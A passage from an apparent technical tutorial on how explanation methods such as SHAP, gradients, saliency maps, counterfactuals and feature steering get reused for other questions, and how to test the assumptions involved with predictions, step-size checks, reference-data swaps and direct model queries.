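Later experiments measured how misleading activations can be. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared the measured effect of steering with a coefficient estimated from activations. Among the directions with the largest coefficients, the coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the steering effect, and it had the wrong sign in 21% to 50% of cases, depending on the setting. An attribution score had the right sign in 379 of 380 cases, even when the researchers steered by ten standard deviations.

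A strong steering effect may not come from the chosen feature alone, because many features have similar directions. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that a feature with many close neighbours needed less amplification to make a model refuse a request than an isolated feature did. The paper's explanation is that amplifying one feature also amplifies its neighbours, and their effects add up if they promote the same behaviour. The output score is therefore useful for steering, but it doesn't prove that the named concept causes the effect.

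*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model designed to make explanation and steering agree. Just before the output, a layer represents labelled concepts as directions and adds up their contributions. The explanation of an output score is therefore an exact sum, and amplifying a concept changes its term in that sum by a known amount. This guarantee covers a single prediction but not a whole passage, because each new word changes the input for later predictions. Part of each prediction also passes through components without labels. The model's average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

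## What the cases share and how to test the assumptions

In each of the seven cases, people take the answer to one question and use it to answer another. The two answers agree only under some assumption, and each assumption suggests a check that would expose a failure:

| Reuse | Question the method answers | Question people use it for | Assumption that links them | Check that would expose a failure |
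|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values read as slopes | How much does each feature contribute to the gap from the average output? | How would a small change in the feature move the output? | The model is linear, and the reader knows each feature's distance from its average | Change the feature slightly and compare |
| Attributions used for recourse | How much does each feature contribute to the gap from a reference? | What change would reverse the decision? | The scores reveal both the direction of each effect and how features combine | Enter the suggested change and see whether the decision flips |
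| Saliency maps read as predictions | How steeply does the score respond to each pixel? | What would the model do if the object changed? | Slopes hold over large changes, pixel effects add up, the model can handle the edited image, and the region stands for the right concept | Edit bright and dark regions realistically |
| Counterfactual examples turned into importance scores | Which similar inputs get another decision? | Which features matter most? | The ranking does not depend on the search settings, and every change was needed | Undo each change, then repeat the search with other settings |
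| Explanations read as findings about the world | What does the model do with its inputs? | What causes the outcome? | The model has learned the true relation, and there is no confounding | Run an experiment or compare with a randomised trial |
| Gradients used in place of interventions | How does the output respond to a tiny change in an internal value? | What happens if another value replaces it? | The output follows a straight line between the two values | Patch a sample of components, including some with low estimates |
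| Fact location used to choose an edit | Which internal state restores the right answer? | Which weights should a developer change? | The layer that carries a fact is the best one to edit | Edit several layers and compare the results |

### Which assumptions a query can settle

Assumptions are easiest to check when the new question is still about the model's output. Anyone who can run the model can raise an applicant's income by £1,000 and see what happens to the score. Replacing one internal value of a language model takes one extra run. Testing a saliency map takes more work, because the tester has to produce a realistic edit and make sure it changed only the intended property.

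Querying the model is less conclusive for counterfactual examples. Queries can show whether changing a feature by itself reverses the decision, but they can't show which feature is "most important" without a definition of importance. As the earlier examples showed, the same features can rank differently by necessity than by sufficiency.

For model editing, a developer has to make the edit and test the edited model, because running the original model is not enough. If the aim is to remove a fact, the test should include trying to bring the fact back by retraining.

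Querying a model cannot settle a claim about the world, and it can even make a false claim seem more credible. In the earlier example, doctors gave a drug mostly to severely ill patients, and the drug had a positive SHAP value. A reader would therefore predict that switching it off lowers the model's output. A query confirms this, which can make the drug seem harmful even though it saves lives.

A refused applicant usually can't query the lender's model and has only the decision and the explanation, so it is useful to know what they can validly conclude from those alone.

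### Explanations that narrow the possibilities

In the 30 November 2026 version of their paper, Günther and colleagues say that a useful explanation should at least narrow down the model's possible predictions on other inputs, beyond what its prediction for the explained input already shows.

Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of models that the user considers plausible, such as all decision trees with at most three levels of splits. The user learns the output $f(x_0)$ and can discard every model that gives a different output there. The explanation $\mathcal E(f,x_0)$ then lets the user discard every model that would have had a different explanation:

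$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal F: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\},\qquad \mathcal F_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}:\mathcal E(g,x_0)=\mathcal E(f,x_0)\}$$

Now draw a random sample of inputs, $S$, and list every combination of predictions that the models in each set could make on it. Write these lists as $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}|_S$ and $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}|_S$. The explanation is informative if

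$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr)>0$$

which means that there is some chance of drawing a sample on which the explanation excludes at least one combination of predictions. An explanation method counts as informative if this holds for all large enough samples, for every model in the set and almost every input.

Suppose the user knows that a model is a straight line and that its output at 2 is 10. Many lines pass through that point, so the output at 5 could be anything. If the explanation gives a slope of 3, only one line fits, and the output at 5 must be 19. Now suppose the line may have tiny wiggles. The wiggles can give the model any slope at 2 without noticeably changing its output anywhere, so a slope of 3 no longer rules out any output at 5.

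Ruling out some models is not enough to meet the standard. The gradient of a decision tree is zero almost everywhere, so a gradient of zero rules out only trees with a split exactly at the input. Moving such a split slightly gives a tree that makes the same predictions on the whole sample, so the user has ruled out some trees but no predictions.

Günther and colleagues prove these results for tabular data:

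| Explanation | Uninformative if the model may be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even with a limit on its slope, or any polynomial | A function with limits on both slope and curvature, or a polynomial with limits on its degree and coefficients |
| SHAP values, marginal replacement | A decision tree of any depth, or a sum of such trees with one for each feature | A tree with a limit on its depth |
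| Counterfactual example, not necessarily the nearest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous or differentiable function | A tree with a limit on its depth, or a function with a limit on its slope if the user also learns the counterfactual's score |
| Nearest counterfactual example | – | A tree of any depth, or any continuous or differentiable function |

The proofs of the negative results all use the fact that a flexible model can satisfy the explanation in a tiny part of the input space and behave in any way allowed on the sampled inputs. For gradients, limiting the curvature prevents this, because the slope then needs some distance to change. If only the slope is limited, it can still switch between permitted values over an arbitrarily short distance.

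The trick works for SHAP because SHAP values depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. If the features are continuous, randomly drawn inputs almost never share an exact value with $x_0$. A deep enough tree can therefore put each sampled input in its own small region, give it any output, and adjust the outputs elsewhere to produce the required SHAP values.

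The result for sums of trees is consistent with Bordt and von Luxburg's proof that marginal SHAP values recover the curves of an additive model, because one input gives only one point on each curve, and a jagged curve can take any value elsewhere. Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of explanations is still uninformative for the same unrestricted models. Someone who plots SHAP values for 500 people and draws a line through the points is making an extra assumption, which may be quite reasonable, that the curve is smooth between them.

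Features that depend on one another can make SHAP uninformative even for simple models. In one example, two features are always equal, and the model has a constant output within each cell of a grid. Marginal replacement also queries combinations in which the features differ. Changing the model's output on those impossible inputs can produce any required SHAP values without affecting a single prediction for real data. (This version of the result assumes that the average output is zero.)

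### What a limit on the model adds

A person who knows a limit on the model can sometimes use an explanation to draw a definite conclusion about other inputs. The kind of limit determines what they can conclude.

A limit on slope can show which inputs near a counterfactual example would get the same result. Suppose a lender approves applicants with scores above 0. It tells a refused applicant that a certain higher income would have given a score of 0.2, and guarantees that a £1,000 change in income never changes the score by more than 0.05. The applicant then knows that any income less than £4,000 from the stated one would also lead to approval, if nothing else changed. Without both the score and the guarantee, the applicant couldn't rule out that approval requires exactly the stated income.

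The nearest counterfactual example needs no such guarantee. By definition, every input closer to the applicant's gets the same refusal, so the applicant can rule out a whole region. But practical search programs rarely prove that the example they return is the nearest, and without that proof the applicant learns the decision only for that one example.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can be no better than guessing for what-if questions, and they note that their theorem still holds when all the possible models have limited slopes.

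With a limit on curvature, a gradient becomes a prediction with a known margin of error. If the slope cannot change by more than $\beta$ per unit of distance, then

$$\bigl|f(x+h)-f(x)-\nabla f(x)^{T}h\bigr|\le\frac{\beta}{2}\lVert h\rVert^2$$

For a single feature with slope $s$, the predicted change for a step $h$ is $sh$. The error is smaller in size than this change for any step shorter than $2|s|/\beta$, so the slope gives the right direction for those steps.

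A limit on tree depth is harder to use. A tree with $K$ levels of splits has at most $2^K$ different outputs, so some combinations of predictions are impossible, but the theorem does not identify which ones. The case of one split is easy because the tree uses only one feature. If a feature has a non-zero SHAP value, changing any other feature will not change the prediction.

SHAP values can mislead a reader even when a tree has only three levels. The college model from the section on recourse can be written as a tree that splits on honours status, field of study and type of home. Its SHAP value for honours status was zero, although honours status was the only feature that would alter the prediction if changed alone. SHAP can therefore be informative about shallow trees while a common reading of its values is still wrong. Günther and colleagues describe informativeness as necessary but not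 sufficient for a useful explanation.

A provider that can't limit the whole model could instead report how stable the explanation is near the input. For a gradient, the provider would state a radius around the input and the fastest rate at which the gradient changes within it. Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient with this information is informative even if the model could be any function with a continuous, bounded slope.

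The standard is weak because an explanation passes if it excludes predictions in a tiny neighbourhood, even one nobody cares about. It is also strict, because an explanation fails if a single very unusual model is a counterexample, even if no ordinary training procedure would produce that model. Günther and colleagues leave probabilistic arguments to future work. A gradient that is uninformative by this standard may therefore still predict a particular trained model quite well, and testing it on that model would show whether it does.

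### Write the new question as a prediction

Many people who use explanations don't test them in this way. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Of these, 44.1% named not knowing how to check an explanation's quality as a difficulty, and 23.5% had either not evaluated whether the explanation matched the model or had assumed that it did. The same share as in the first group, 44.1%, compared explanations with expert knowledge. The survey is small, but the last figure is a concern because a model can be wrong in ways that experts would not expect, so an explanation can seem plausible to an expert without describing the model.

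Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend that papers make falsifiable claims, which are claims that an experiment could refute. For a reused explanation, this means turning the new question into a prediction before running the model. "Income matters most for this applicant" is too vague. A testable version would be "If income rises by £5,000 and nothing else changes, the score will rise by at least 2 points."

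A good prediction includes which feature will change, by how much, what happens to the other features, and the expected result. It should also include the rule used to derive the prediction from the explanation. If a tester chooses a threshold after seeing the results, the rule will look better than it is. Ye and colleagues' accuracy figures for question-answering models had this problem.

Writing down the prediction can expose a mismatch before any testing. Someone trying to get "at least 2 points" from a SHAP chart will notice that it contains no rate of change, and someone predicting the effect of dyeing a dog's coat will notice that a saliency map has no scale for colour.

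### Compare predicted and actual changes on fresh inputs

The next step is to make the change and record what the model does:

$$\text{actual change}=f(x_j+h,\,x_{-j})-f(x)$$

Here $x_j$ is the feature that changes by $h$, and $x_{-j}$ is all the other features. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2022) calls this difference a forward marginal effect and recommends it over the derivative for nonlinear models. It works for decision trees and for changes to several features at once. The R package described in *fmeffects* (2023) calculates it for any step $h$ the user chooses.

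The test must use inputs that were not used to produce the explanation or choose the rule. Han and colleagues point out that LIME software generally does not hold out any of the altered copies for testing, although holding out test data is standard in machine learning. Its linear model can therefore overfit when there are few copies, and a good fit on those copies is then weak evidence that the model will fit new ones.

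Testing an assumption on one input is not enough, even if the result looks convincing. For example, we can test the rule that a positive SHAP value means a small rise in the feature will raise the output, using the earlier function $f=4a(1-a)+b$ with $a$ and $b$ uniform between 0 and 1. The rule works at $a=0.3$, where the SHAP value of $a$ is +0.17 and the slope is +1.6. It fails at $a=0.7$, where the SHAP value is the same but the slope is −1.6. Over the whole range of $a$, the rule is right exactly half the time.

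A single average can hide errors of this kind. The slope for $a$ is positive below 0.5 and equally negative above it, so it averages zero even though $a$ has an effect. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore divide the inputs into groups with similar effects and report an average for each group. A tester can do the same with prediction errors, which may show that a rule works for most applicants but fails for those with low incomes.

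The results also need a simple baseline for comparison. If only one in ten changes reverses a decision, someone who always predicts "no reversal" will be right 90% of the time without looking at any explanation.

### Vary the step size

A slope that predicts small changes well may fail for the changes that people actually care about. For the same function at the input (0.7, 0.5), the slope with respect to $a$ is −1.6. Multiplying it by the step gives the predicted change:

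| Change in $a$ | Change predicted by the slope | Actual change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise of 0.01 | −0.016 | −0.0164 | 0.0004 |
| Rise of 0.1 | −0.16 | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Fall of 0.1 | +0.16 | +0.12 | 0.04 |
| Fall of 0.2 | +0.32 | +0.16 | 0.16 |
| Fall of 0.4 | +0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Fall of 0.6 | +0.96 | −0.48 | 1.44 |

For a rise of 0.1, the prediction has the right sign and is about the right size. For a fall of 0.4, the slope predicts a large increase, but the output does not change, because the curve has the same height at 0.3 as at 0.7. For a fall of 0.6, the slope predicts an increase, but the output decreases.

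These errors match the formula for limited curvature. The slope of $4a(1-a)$ changes by 8 for each unit of $a$, so $\beta=8$ and the error is at most $4h^2$, which is 0.04 for a step of 0.1 and 0.64 for a step of 0.4. The formula also guarantees the right direction for any step shorter than $2\times1.6/8=0.4$, the step at which the prediction fails.

A tester who doesn't know the model's formula can still learn from how the error changes as the step shrinks. On a smooth curve, halving a small step cuts the error to about a quarter. If the error doesn't shrink this way, the output may jump nearby, as a decision tree's output does at its thresholds. Steps can also be too small. When Bilodeau and colleagues tried steps below about 1% of a feature's range, the computer's limited precision sometimes made the output appear not to change at all.

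A correct figure for the whole step doesn't always show what happens along the way. During the fall of 0.4, the first part of the function climbs from 0.84 to 1 and then drops back to 0.84. Its net change is zero, but halfway through the step it has risen by 0.16. Scholbeck and colleagues address this with a measure of how closely the model follows a straight line between the two end points. A tester can get much of the same information by querying the model at a few points in between.

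Large steps are also more likely to produce inputs unlike the training data, where models often behave unreliably. In an example with Boston housing data, Scholbeck and colleagues raise the average number of rooms from 6.54 to 7.54 and keep everything else the same. Areas with larger homes probably differ in other ways too, so the tester should check whether the data contain anything like the altered input. If they don't, the query still shows what the model outputs, but that output may be a poor guide to real cases.

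### Swap the reference data or the perturbation set

A conclusion may depend on the particular inputs that a method used. To check, a tester can repeat the analysis with a new set of reference data for SHAP, another baseline for Integrated Gradients, or another contrasting prompt for activation patching, and see whether the conclusion changes.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* describes a refused loan for which two runs of SHAP on the same model shared none of their top three features. In the first run, these were the credit amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In the second, they were savings, the state of the applicant's current account and credit history. The model was highly confident in the refusal, so a confident prediction doesn't guarantee a stable explanation.

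The paper's experiments used 100 reference cases per run, a common number in SHAP's own tutorials. Differences between runs were widespread across four data sets and several kinds of model. They were also easy to miss, because the usual measure, the distance between the two lists of SHAP values, could be small even when the top feature had changed. A tester should therefore compare whatever the reader will use. If the reader will act on the top three features, the tester should check whether those three stay the same.

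The result can change for two reasons, which call for different remedies. Two random samples from the same population estimate the same SHAP values, so if they disagree, a larger sample should help. But if one sample is drawn from all applicants and the other only from approved ones, the SHAP values are answers to different questions, and a larger sample won't make them agree.

Agreement between runs can also be misleading. One way to stabilise SHAP is to replace the reference data with a small number of cluster averages. In the same experiments, this made the explanations more similar across runs, but they could differ sharply from those that used the full training data.

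The tester can also change the width of LIME's neighbourhood or the distance measure in a counterfactual search. The test should alter the inputs in a way that matches the new question, because Han and colleagues found that the type of alteration largely determines which method looks best. For example, setting features to zero is a poor test for someone who wants to know the effect of a 5% rise in a feature.

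### Try a model with a known answer

Another useful test is to apply the method and the intended reading to a model simple enough to work out by hand. A reading that fails there is unlikely to be safe on a network. In the linear model $3a+2b$ from the section on SHAP and slopes, $a$ had a SHAP value of −3 when $a=0$, although raising $a$ always raises the output. This case refutes the rule that a negative SHAP value means raising the feature lowers the output.

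Passing on a linear model is much weaker evidence, because many methods that differ on curved models give equivalent results there. A better test model has the features that could break the assumption in question:

- For a claim about slopes, it should have a curve.
- For advice about which change to make, it should have features that work only in combination, like the debt and income rules of the strict lender.
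- For a claim about relevance in images, it should have a region that carries no information, like the fixed pattern in BlockMNIST.
- For a claim about where a model stores knowledge, the developers should choose the location themselves, as Boglioni and colleagues did.

The tester can also generate data from a known formula, train the same kind of model that is in use on those data, and compare the conclusions with the formula. Ragodos and colleagues did this and found that explanations of accurate models usually gave the right direction for an effect but sometimes ranked features very inaccurately. Unlike the other checks, this one covers errors that come from what the model learned. It only helps if the artificial data resemble the real data, which may contain confounding that nobody thought to include.

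### Ask the model directly

If the tester can query the model, the explanation may be unnecessary. To find the effect of one stated change, such as £5,000 more income, the tester can query the model with the original input and again with the altered input. Comparing the two outputs gives an exact answer for that model and applicant.

Finding out whether any change within a range would matter takes more queries, and Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many. Suppose a feature can rise by up to $\delta$, and the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of the feature. The tester wants to detect whether the output changes by at least $\varepsilon$ anywhere in that range, so they make $n$ queries at random points in it and look for any change at all.

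If the output changes by $\varepsilon$ at some point, the limit on the slope means that it must still differ from the original anywhere closer than $\varepsilon/L$. This gives a stretch of length $2\varepsilon/L$ in which a query would reveal the change. A random query lands there with probability $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$, so

$$\Pr(\text{detection})=1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

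With $\varepsilon=0.01$, $L=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, each query has a 40% chance of detecting the change, so five queries detect it with probability $1-0.6^5\approx0.92$. If the feature has no effect, the test never gives a false alarm.

The calculation assumes the whole stretch lies inside the range. If the output changes by $\varepsilon$ only at the far end, half the stretch falls outside the range, and the chance per query drops to 20%. Five queries then detect the change 67% of the time in the worst case.

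Evenly spaced queries avoid this problem. With three queries, at one sixth, one half and five sixths of the range, every point is within 0.0084 of a query. That is less than $\varepsilon/L=0.01$, so the queries are certain to detect the change.

The number of queries needed rises quickly if several features can change together. A query must then land close enough in every feature, so for ten features the chance per query is $0.4^{10}$, or about one in 9,500. Bilodeau and colleagues give roughly 20,000 queries for a detection rate above 90%; by the formula, 20,000 queries reach 88% and about 22,000 reach 90%. In the worst case, where the change occurs only in a far corner of the range, it takes about 22 million random queries. A grid with three points per feature needs $3^{10}=59{,}049$ queries and cannot miss the change.

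These numbers are large, but explanations can also take a lot of computation. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, one explanation for a model with ten features used up to 1,024 subsets of features and 100 reference cases, or about 100,000 model outputs. Testing the ten features one at a time for an increase would take 30 queries and answer the what-if question directly.

The weak point is the assumed limit on the slope, $L$. If the true limit is 10 instead of 1, five random queries detect the change only about 10% of the time in the worst case, and a grid for one feature needs 26 points. Few lenders or developers know this limit for a neural network. So direct querying also requires an assumption about the model whenever the question covers more inputs than the tester can try, but it requires none when the question is about one stated change.

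### After a passed check

A passed check supports the reading only for the kinds of inputs and changes tested. If a rule predicts the right direction for 60 out of 60 randomly chosen applicants, its true failure rate could still be nearly 5%, at 95% confidence. The failures might also be concentrated in one group. If the test includes few applicants over 70, a rule could fail for all of them and still pass.

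Testing one feature at a time also doesn't show the effect of changing several together. At the strict lender, neither clearing the debt nor raising income changes the decision on its own, but doing both secures approval. The two separate tests would wrongly suggest that neither feature matters.

A correct prediction also does not show that the explanation was correct for the right reason. A saliency map may highlight an object when the model is responding to the background that usually appears with it. An edit that removes both will seem to confirm the map. To find out which one affects the output, the tester has to change the object and leave the background alone.

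The result applies only to the version of the model that was tested. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, retraining the same type of model with a different random seed changed the explanations, and on small data sets it usually changed them more than drawing new reference data did. A lender that retrains its model every few months would have to repeat the checks each time.
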